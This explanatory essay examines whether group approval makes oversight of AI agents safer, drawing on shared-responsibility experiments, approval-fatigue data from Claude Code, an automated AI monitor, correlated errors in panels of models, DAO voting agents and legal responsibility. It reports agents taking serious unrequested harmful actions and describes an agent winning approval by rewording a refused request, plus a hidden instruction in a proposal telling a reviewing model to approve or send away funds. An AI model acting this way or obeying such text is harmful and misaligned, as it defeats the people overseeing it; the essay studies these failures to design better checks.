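Engineers often add redundancy, meaning backup parts or people in case the first ones fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan explained in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) how this can backfire. He asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer, and described three ways they might not.

The first is a single failure that disables several safeguards at once, or that a safeguard itself causes. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. Bybit's shared signing page was also part of the company's protection, and the attackers got in through it. Adding guards brings a related danger, because each one is another person who might steal.

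The second problem is free-riding, which Sagan called social shirking and which jury models also predict. The hospital studies fit this explanation, although heavy workloads could produce the same behaviour.

The third problem is overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they feel protected. Suppose the common fund replaces its treasurer with a 2-of-3 group, which cuts the false approval rate from 20% to 10.4%. Reassured, the members raise the limit on a single transfer from $2 million to $4 million. The average loss from a harmful transfer at the limit then rises from $400,000 to $416,000, even though approvals now take up three people's time instead of one's.

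Sagan's argument allows for a second approver, but only one who brings something the first lacks. The better results in these records involve such approvers. A nurse who asked for an optional check gave a colleague a specific doubt to resolve. Wikipedia's reviewers have the edits from a trial to examine, and DORA's preferred reviewer knows the code and sees it while it is still easy to change.

An approver who telephones the payee, as in the earlier example, also brings new information. To avoid being primed by the agent's request, the caller should take the phone number from the fund's own records and write down the account number the payee gives before the software shows the one in the request.

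## Experiments on people who approve

Organizations usually ask for a second approver when the stakes are high, so the effect of sharing a decision cannot be separated from the effect of high stakes using their records. Economists have avoided this problem in experiments by giving the same choice, one that harms someone else, to people alone and to people in groups. Experiments on AI agents have tested how well individuals, rather than groups, review an agent's requests.

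People may like group decisions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* (2019) that deciding together shields people from regret, stress and punishment if things go badly. A treasurer who asks for two co-signers may want to protect the fund or to share the blame if money goes missing.

### When one refusal seems useless

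Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to have mice killed. In one condition, 124 participants each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 participants decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Each received €10 for choosing to kill, and if even one member did so, all eight of the group's mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

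When deciding alone, 46.0% of participants chose to kill, compared with 58.6% in groups. If deciding in a group had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The participants most willing to take the money were those who thought at least one of the other seven would probably take it, since their own refusal would then save nothing. About 18% of those who were certain that their refusal was useless still refused.

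All 16 groups killed their mice, but this was mainly due to the rule. If each of eight people agrees to kill with a probability of 46%, at least one will do so in 99.3% of groups, even if being in a group changes nobody's behaviour. Most approval gates require more than one approval. If approvers had the same two rates of harmful choices and decided independently, the gate would let through:

| Rule | Harm approved at the rate for people alone (46.0%) | Harm approved at the rate for people in groups (58.6%) |
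|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 44% | 63% |
| 3-of-3 | 10% | 20% |

A 2-of-3 group would therefore do slightly better than one person if sharing the decision had no effect on its members, and much worse if it had the effect that Falk and colleagues measured. A group that required unanimity would do better than one person in either case. But the experiment did not test these thresholds, and people may behave differently when a single refusal would prevent the harm.

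A second experiment, with 481 participants, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% did. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Group members had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would matter, and the first round partly corrected this. Approvers who repeatedly see proposals pass despite their objections could similarly become discouraged.

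In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see whether anyone had already cancelled the donation. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, and only two of the 30 groups made a donation. However, most of the selfish choices came after the donation was lost, when about 95% kept the money. Among those who could still save the donation, only about 32% kept the money in the first round. Of the people who chose first in their group, 43.3% kept the money, which was not significantly more than among people deciding alone. Being in a group therefore does not always weaken people's sense of responsibility, but this result did not last into the second round, when 76.7% of first movers kept the money.

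Every participant in these experiments knew what harm the choice would do, so the experiments measure temptation. They are most relevant to approvers who have taken a bribe or stand to gain from a bad proposal, and less relevant to an honest approver who overlooks a false account number.

### When both people must agree

If every approver must consent, nobody can claim that the action would have gone ahead anyway. People may still behave worse than they would if they decided alone, according to Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version of their experiment, one person divided money with a random stranger. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that 74% chose the fair division, which cost them $1 and gave the stranger $4 more.

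In another version, two people chose at once, and the unfair division took effect only if both picked it. Significantly fewer people chose fairly, although each could have guaranteed a fair result alone. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) suggests that people showed their true preferences once nobody could be singled out for blame. If so, the 20% figure for a 3-of-3 gate may be too optimistic. But the sums were small and the participants were strangers, whereas signers who work together may have to face each other after a bad decision.

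Many organizations try to prevent corruption by requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. A briber then has to win over two people, or two people have to agree to pay a bribe. Experiments on whether this works have had mixed results. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that the principle increased corrupt behaviour in a standard corruption game. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied it to the people offering the bribe. It made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

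Repetition therefore helped in the bribery game but did harm in the charity experiment. A fund's signers also decide together repeatedly, and neither result is enough to predict whether repetition would help or harm their decisions. Groups have a better record when their members all want the right answer. In the jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, for example, larger juries under a unanimity rule convicted fewer innocent defendants. An organization that uses group approval should first make sure that its approvers cannot profit from a harmful action.

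### Who gets the blame

The prospect of blame might keep approvers careful, if people blame individual members of a group at all. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, tested this with 144 students in groups of six. Three members voted in turn, with everyone watching, on how to divide 30 points. They could give everyone five points, or give nine to each voter and one to each of the three members without a vote. One of the three non-voters could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the voters. When the unfair division won, the average deductions were:

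| How the person voted | Points lost |
|---|---|
| For the unfair division, casting the deciding vote | 2.12 |
| For the unfair division while the result was still open, without deciding it | 1.72 |
| For the unfair division after two others had settled the result | 0.86 |
| For the fair division | 0.15 |

The three voters together lost an average of 4.0 to 4.3 points, whatever order they voted in. The voter who lost the most took 44% to 58% of that total. Each voter therefore received only part of the punishment, but the experiment had no condition with a single decision-maker, so it cannot show whether one person would have received all of it.

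Some voters avoided casting the deciding vote. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unfair division when they voted last and their vote decided the result. But nine of these 43 voted for the fair division when they came second and the first voter had already chosen the unfair one, which left the last voter to decide and take most of the blame. Second voters who did this ended up with 7.75 points on average, compared with 7.10 for those who cast the deciding vote themselves. If approvers of an agent's action sign in a visible order, one who wants the action to go ahead could refuse early and let a colleague provide the last signature, and the record would then make them look more cautious than the colleagues who signed.

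The extra blame for casting the deciding vote is small and may not be reliable. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) did not reproduce it in a version that also marked one division as the default, where punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with five voters and five recipients in each group, and about 180 participants in all. Recipients punished people mainly for their own choices, with extra punishment for casting the deciding vote but not for being the first to choose the unfair division. Some recipients hardly punished anyone.

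All three experiments found that people base blame on how each member voted. An approval gate that records individual votes, including refusals, therefore keeps information relevant to blame, which a vote total omits. But the voters in these games openly chose to enrich themselves. Someone who approved an agent's theft can say that the agent's summary was misleading, and a court or an employer, rather than the victims, may judge that excuse.

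### Approval fatigue

Millions of people already approve AI agents' actions one at a time, mostly while programming. Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to stop and ask before running a command or changing a file. Each permission prompt is an approval gate with one approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

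According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure for the same product was 93%. As with DAO votes and change boards, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Other figures make fatigue a more likely explanation. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

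Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, which suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at its separate steps. But they may also reject plans for other reasons, such as preferring another approach, rather than because they see a danger. If people do read plans more closely, this is another argument for having a group vote on an agent's complete plan.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

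| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

One interviewee complained that the agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The answers suggest that people try to save their attention for risky requests, which is sensible if they can tell which requests are risky. But 62.6% of the full sample sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and a person who relies on the agent's description may not recognize a risky request. The respondents were volunteers recruited through industry contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate how carefully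 they read. The finding that many practitioners admit to approving requests without reading them is therefore more reliable than the finding that almost half read carefully.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which an AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic's totals imply the following overlap:

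| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

When most reviewers miss a danger, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single reviewer is, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Three independent testers would approve 95% of these commands if two approvals were enough, compared with 86% for one tester. Requiring all three to approve would lower the figure to 64%. Matching auto mode would require unanimous approval from about 15 testers.

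Adding a human check to the automated one would also have helped little. Requiring both to approve would have let through 110 commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so testers and auto mode tended to overlook the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and it did not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the same experiment. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is less direct. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions,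 and users who chose auto mode may have differed from those who approved actions manually.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, the kind of action an approval gate is for.

People stop more harmful requests when they expect them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were harmful, volunteers stopped at least 45% of the harmful ones with every screen design. A signer who has approved hundreds of honest payments is more like Anthropic's testers than like these volunteers.

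### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid some fatigue by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the assigned task. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond it.

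Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
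|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about actions beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Rules gave the weakest protection. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant requested approval, and they then approved two-thirds of the requests for actions beyond the task. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people asked to approve every action (95% interval, 8 to 32 points). The difference from automated review was less certain.

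People also did not always keep to their stated limits. Before the simulated day began, participants in the rules group said which example actions they would never allow. When the assistant later asked them about such actions, they approved 24 of 56. This casts some doubt on a survey finding by Salerno and colleagues, in which 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

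The automated review worked better than it appears from the table. The AI model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task, and the participants then approved almost half of those seven. If the software had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. An organization could accept blocking some required actions when they are large payments, but not when they are calendar entries.

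Going beyond the task is not always harmful. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. The study was a simulation in which nobody could lose money. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited some participants for the rules group only, but the main result was similar among the 94 participants recruited before then.

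### A trial of group approval

Yan, Anthropic and Hossain and colleagues all tested people who reviewed requests alone, so their results cannot show whether a group vote would stop more harmful actions. The experiments on shared responsibility did use groups, but nobody in them had to read a proposal or spot a deception. A trial could combine the two by asking people to approve payments that an AI agent proposes for a common fund, with random assignment to one of four arrangements:

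| Arrangement | People per session | People needed for 110 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One named reviewer, who must explain any harmful approval | 1 | 110 |
| One anonymous reviewer | 1 | 110 |
| Three named reviewers under a 2-of-3 rule, each of whom must explain a harmful approval | 3 | 330 |
| Fifteen anonymous voters, who may abstain, with a majority of votes cast deciding | 15 | 1,650 |

The experiment includes a single anonymous reviewer because a large vote involves more people than a treasurer's decision and also lets each of them more easily avoid answering for it. Comparing the two single reviewers, one named and one anonymous, shows the effect of having to answer for a decision. Comparing different numbers of reviewers, while keeping them all named or all anonymous, shows the effect of group size.

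Every session would use the same 100 proposals. A session needs to be this long because Anthropic's testers missed far more after 50 prompts. Two of the proposals would be harmful. The agent's summary of one would contain a warning sign. The summary of the other would look normal, and only a person who opened the original invoice would see that the account number was wrong. Participants would know that thefts sometimes occur but not how many to expect. The software would never carry out a payment.

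With 110 sessions, each arrangement would face 220 harmful proposals. That would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false approvals from 20% to 10.4%, which voting theory predicts for a 2-of-3 group. It would also be enough to detect a rise from 86% to 95%, which would follow if the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. The trial would need somewhat more sessions if people who miss one theft are likely to miss the other. The researchers would also count blocked good payments, so that a group could not win by refusing everything.

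The software would record when each person opened the proposal, opened the invoice and voted. It would hide all votes until everyone had voted. People can open a page without reading it, so the software would occasionally ask a simple question afterwards, such as who was receiving the money. Dividing the number of thefts stopped by the total hours of reading would show whether three people's time was well spent. A fund might stop more thefts with one reviewer who has three times as long for each proposal.

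To help explain the result, researchers could combine the decisions of three named reviewers who worked alone, as if they had voted under a 2-of-3 rule. If these artificial groups approved more thefts than the formula for independent votes predicts, the reviewers were making the same mistakes. If real groups did worse than the artificial ones, and their members also read for less time, people were leaving the work to one another. Leaving the work to others would not have to have a very large effect to matter. In the charity experiment, selfish choices were 47% more common in groups than among individuals. The same proportional increase in missed thefts would raise each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 29%, the level at which a 2-of-3 group loses its advantage over a single reviewer.

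The trial could also measure blame. Other participants would own shares in the fund, learn how each named approver had voted on a theft, and decide how much pay to deduct, as in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues. This would show whether three approvers together are punished as much as one person who made the same mistake.

Paid volunteers do not risk their jobs, and a session of a few hours cannot reproduce years of routine. The next step would be to plant harmless test payments among the real ones in organizations that already use approval gates. This would be slow, since ten funds each planting two test payments a month would need 11 months to reach 220 for a single arrangement.

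## Tests of AI models as voters

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. AI models do not tire, and several proposals would give them some or all of the approvers' work. A model could advise voters, vote as one person's delegate, or sit on a panel of models that must agree before an agent acts.

*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) describes a method that splits a decision into a question, options and weighted criteria. For the $2 million transfer, the criteria might be the expected return and the risk of fraud. At first, people score each option. Later, AI agents that represent different groups produce the scores as advice, and people keep the final say. In the last stage, the agents decide alone. If a proposal is refused, the scores show why, which a yes-or-no vote does not.

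Jansen and Verdot cite work by Chen and colleagues in which an AI adviser's recommendations matched about 97% of past human decisions. Chen and colleagues also predict that turnout would rise by around 40%, but that figure comes from simulations.

### Personal stewards and AI delegates

On 21 February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed giving each DAO member a personal AI model that votes for them. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he sees limited human attention as the main weakness of DAOs and democracies. He rejects the idea that "AI becomes the government" and wants each model to follow its user's values. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes models that vote on thousands of routine decisions and refer the important ones to their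 users.

The proposal would also keep votes private. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove they are eligible to vote without revealing who they are, and on secure computing environments that protect sensitive data. Secret votes make bribery harder, but if the stewards approve a theft, secrecy also hides whose stewards voted for it. The technology also has limits, and *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) acknowledges that attackers often break one kind of secure hardware.

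Event Horizon's *Agentic governance* describes a service that offers voting agents. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several DAOs are experimenting with AI delegates, and cites a 2024 discussion of personalized voting agents in the forum of Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum.

The company that runs a personal delegate can influence how it votes. If one provider served holders of 40% of the tokens, a change to its model or instructions could shift all those votes at once. The provider would then have the kind of power that Convex and Aura gained by locking other people's tokens.

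### How DAO-AI votes

Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Just over half of the proposals came from the exchange Balancer and a related service, Aura. The AI voter used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

The agent starts with the web address of a proposal on Snapshot. Separate tools collect the text and voting history, measure whether forum comments are positive or negative, track how the vote developed, and retrieve token prices and users' deposits. The agent also looks for similar past proposals and treats later falls in price or deposits as signs that they failed. Its instructions are to choose the option that will most help the organization grow in the long term, and to treat the running vote count as only one piece of information. It then picks one option and writes a justification.

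The agent chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases. On average, the option it chose had the support of 91% of the voting power on a proposal and 91% of the individual voters.

| Type of proposal | Number | Human agreement with the result | Agent's agreement with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, does not call for a change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
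| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, does not call for a change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Capponi and colleagues emphasize that the average human voter, among those who voted at least five times, agreed with the result only 76.6% of the time. Weighting the human figures in the table by number of proposals gives about 88%. In a comparison weighted by voting power, the agent leads 91.2% to 90.8%. The agent's advantage therefore ranges from 16 percentage points to almost nothing, depending on the method.

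### Why agreement is weak evidence of judgment

Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. In the four DAOs that Messias and Ide studied, the software carried out 90% to 95% of the proposals that nobody cancelled. A program that approved every proposal without reading it would have matched those results about as often as DAO-AI matched the outcomes in its own sample. The comparison is rough, because those were binding votes on the blockchain, while DAO-AI's sample comes from Snapshot.

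The 156 contested proposals, in which the winner had at most 60% of the voting power, are a harder test. The agent matched the result on 54.2% of them. On the 118 with two options, it matched 58.1%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 67%, so it may have done no better than a coin toss.

On contested proposals, the agent's choice had the support of 66.8% of voters but only 45.3% of the voting power. The agent tended to side with most voters against the largest holders, who may have been wrong, so its failure to match these results does not prove bad judgment either.

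Scoring agents by how often they agree with a DAO's past votes can rank an agent that stops no thefts above one that stops them all. Suppose the common fund's DAO approved 1,000 past transfers, ten of which were thefts. An agent that approves every transfer would score 100%, while one that refuses only the ten thefts would score 99%.

Capponi and colleagues also checked whether token prices rose after the decisions the agent supported. For two-option proposals that called for a change, prices rose 45.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the DAOs' own decisions. The researchers consider this evidence that the agent's choices make economic sense. But the two figures were bound to be close because the agent and the DAOs nearly always chose the same option, and a price movement over a few days is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound.

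When the agent voted at the start, without the discussion or the running count, its vote still matched the result 91.7% of the time. It was therefore not simply copying the leading side, although it may have learned some older results during training.

A better test would mix ordinary proposals with known attacks, such as those on BonkDAO and Term Finance, and count how many of each the model approves. It would also need newly written attacks, because the known ones may be in the model's training data.

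### How often models make the same mistake

A panel of models protects a fund only if its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

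The 60% figure cannot be used directly for an approval gate, because when the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure is how often both models are wrong about the same action.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether AI models err independently, using nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. By the formula for correlated votes, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.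 More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

The sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the best model also beat the panel on two other sets of language questions, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

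Newer models also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were wrong about 8% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be wrong about 1.8% of the time, but it was wrong 6.7% of the time. On 300 cases about safety, the models were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority was right only 68% of the time.

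### A 2-of-3 panel of models

In the 400 cases, the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok had an average correlation of 0.56. To see what that could mean for the common fund, suppose each of three models has the treasurer's error rates of 20% and 10%. The simplest pattern with this correlation is that the models act as a single reviewer on 56% of transfers and judge the other 44% independently. A 2-of-3 panel then approves

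0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 10.4% = 15.8%

of harmful transfers.

| Rule | Harmful transfers approved | Good transfers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| 2-of-3, independent | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 2-of-3, correlation 0.56 | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| 3-of-3, independent | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-3, correlation 0.56 | 11.6% | 17.5% |

The 2-of-3 panel still does better than one model, but the improvement is less than half of what independent voters would bring. Correlated errors affect the unanimity rule most, and it lets through about 14 times as many harmful transfers as it would with independent voters.

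These figures are only an illustration, because choosing between two answers is a different task from spotting a theft. They also depend on the assumed pattern of shared error. Other patterns with the same average correlation would put the 2-of-3 panel's false approval rate anywhere between 13% and 27%, so the panel could do worse than a single model. For the 400 cases themselves, the simple pattern predicts that the majority would be wrong 5.3% of the time, but it was wrong 6.7% of the time.

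Choosing models from several developers does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but adding weaker models to a panel also adds more errors. A panel of six leading models and five small ones had the most accurate majority vote on the safety cases, at 71.3%. On the other 400 cases, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

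A low average correlation between votes can also be misleading. In one test, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim changed the answer key to go against a group of models that shared a bias towards answers in a particular position. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An attacker who finds a weakness shared by two members of a 2-of-3 panel need not fool the third. The researchers recommend measuring a panel's errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on it. For the common fund, those cases should include thefts.

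Jansen and Verdot suggest using statistics to flag unusual votes as possible manipulation. When the models on a panel share the same errors, an unusual vote may come from the only model that noticed the theft, so the software should send that vote to a person rather than discount it.

### When the agent argues its case

The agent seeking approval usually writes the proposal, so it can try to influence every model on the panel at once. The proposal may contain a misleading argument or, if an attacker has hijacked the agent, a hidden instruction to approve. Buterin's April post includes a joke example, a sentence that tells any AI model reading it to send away its owner's cryptocurrency. A model may obey such a sentence even though a human reader would laugh at it.

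An agent may also get approval by asking again. Buterin tested an AI assistant with a request to send a scam email. The assistant refused the first time, but the second time it only advised him to reconsider before sending. If each attempt is independent, an agent that can try three times has the same 48.8% chance of succeeding as a thief facing a 1-of-3 rule. Approval software should therefore recognize a reworded request for the same payment and send it to a person.

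The panel would be harder to persuade if it received the exact action and a separate monitor's record of earlier steps, as in the Cumulative Consent Ledger, instead of the agent's argument for the action. Its members could also examine different evidence. For example, one might compare the account number with the original invoice while another checks the program that will run.

The models in Kohli's study and in that of Hossain, Yousefi and Lim voted separately, so the results do not show whether discussion would help. If one model has checked the invoice and found that the account number is wrong, discussion can pass that finding to the others. But a model that the agent has persuaded can also pass the agent's argument to the rest. Discussion did not help the two newsroom agents spot the forged board minutes. A panel could record sealed votes, allow discussion, vote again, and refer the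 transfer to a person if any model changes from refusal to approval.

### One human and one model

In his April post, Buterin recommends requiring both a human and a model to approve risky actions. People get distracted and do not study databases of known scams, while models also make mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. If the two fail in different ways, each can catch mistakes the other misses. The human could override the model's refusal, but only after a delay or extra steps.

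At the treasurer's error rates, and if the judgments are independent, this 2-of-2 rule would approve 4% of harmful transfers, compared with 15.8% for the three models. It would block 19% of good transfers and require one human reading per transfer.

Some evidence suggests that people add independence. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the annotators were answering questions about language, not approving many requests a day. In Anthropic's test, adding the testers' approval to the automated check would have stopped hardly any more of the dangerous commands.

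The human therefore needs a different task, such as telephoning the payee, and should finish it before the model's verdict can prime them.

### Full turnout and the missing person

The strongest reason to let models vote is that they can read every proposal, however dull. Few token holders vote, and attackers have exploited this. Even a mediocre model could have flagged the meaningless test proposals at Synthetify.

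Stewards could also make it more expensive to buy a winning vote. At $5 a token, an attacker can reach the common fund's quorum for $2 million if nobody else votes. If stewards reliably cast 3 million votes against thefts, the attacker needs more than $15 million worth of tokens. But if all those stewards use the same model and the attacker finds a description that fools it, their votes will approve the theft without the attacker having to buy any.

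A model that reads everything also gives the fund's members no one to hold responsible. They cannot dismiss it or deduct its pay. Its user can say they never saw the proposal, and its developer can say it knew nothing about the transfer. The model's written justification may help investigators find out what went wrong, but it does not make anyone bear the consequences.

The DAO could hold each user responsible for their steward's votes, but small holders have as little reason to check those votes as they have to read the proposals. A more practical arrangement is to make one named person, such as the treasurer, responsible for choosing the models, testing them on known thefts and signing any large transfer they approve.

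## Who answers in law for a group's approval

Suppose five signers approve an AI agent's $2 million transfer, which turns out to be a theft. It is easy to see that the group approved it, much harder to say which of the five should answer for it, and harder still to make any of them pay. Philosophers have written for decades about who is responsible for what a group does. American courts faced the problem of making members pay when people began to sue decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

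### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores subordinates who made the real choice. He also rejected blaming the whole organization equally, because that treats an official who objected like the one who pushed the decision through. He preferred to ask what each person did and knew, and did not accept "somebody else would have done it" as an excuse.

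The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees made this test more exact in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012). On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they acted as agents, their action helped to cause it, and they had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute. An action helped to cause an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actions sufficient to produce it. With five approvals under a 3-of-5 threshold, no single approval was necessary, because the other four were enough. But each approval was a necessary part of every set of three that included it, so all five signers contributed to the theft. Each of them could also have refused.

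A lopsided vote therefore still leaves someone responsible. But Braham and van Hees argued in *Responsibility Voids* (2011) that a committee can produce an outcome for which no member is individually responsible. The fund's separate votes on the two claims about its new payment software can be read as an example. Approver A accepted both claims, B accepted only the one about the backup, and C accepted only the one about the reversal procedure. Both claims passed, although B and C thought the plan unsafe.

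Suppose the change proves irreversible and the fund loses its records. A was wrong about the reversal procedure, but the mistake was reasonable on the evidence. C made the same mistake and still thought the plan should stop. B was right about the danger, but the plan would not have been approved without B's vote for the backup. B could have avoided contributing only by calling a sound backup unsound. If approvers have a duty to answer each question honestly, it is hard to blame any of the three.

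The gap depends on that narrow view of an approver's duty, since B or C could have pointed out that the group was about to start something most of its members thought unsafe. Whoever let the agent split the question in two also made a choice, and may be the best person to ask about it.

Philip Pettit argues instead, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), that a group can itself be responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can form a judgment about them, and can control what it does based on that judgment. Individual members may be responsible too, but their shares need not add up to all of the responsibility. If the law blamed only individuals, people who wanted to do harm could arrange their organization so that none of them was fully to blame. On this view, the fund should answer for the lost records even if A, B and C have good excuses.

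Whether a DAO meets Pettit's conditions is less clear. A committee that talks, notices contradictions and corrects them can plausibly form a judgment of its own, but several thousand token holders who never compare their reasons may only produce a vote count. Holding the group responsible also has a drawback, since a fine on the common fund takes money from B, who was right, and from members who never voted.

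### Three lawsuits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California faced a legal version of Pettit's question in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, accused Ooki DAO of running an unregistered trading platform. The company bZeroX had run the same software until August 2021, when it handed control to token holders. According to the CFTC, the founders expected this change to put the platform beyond the reach of American law.

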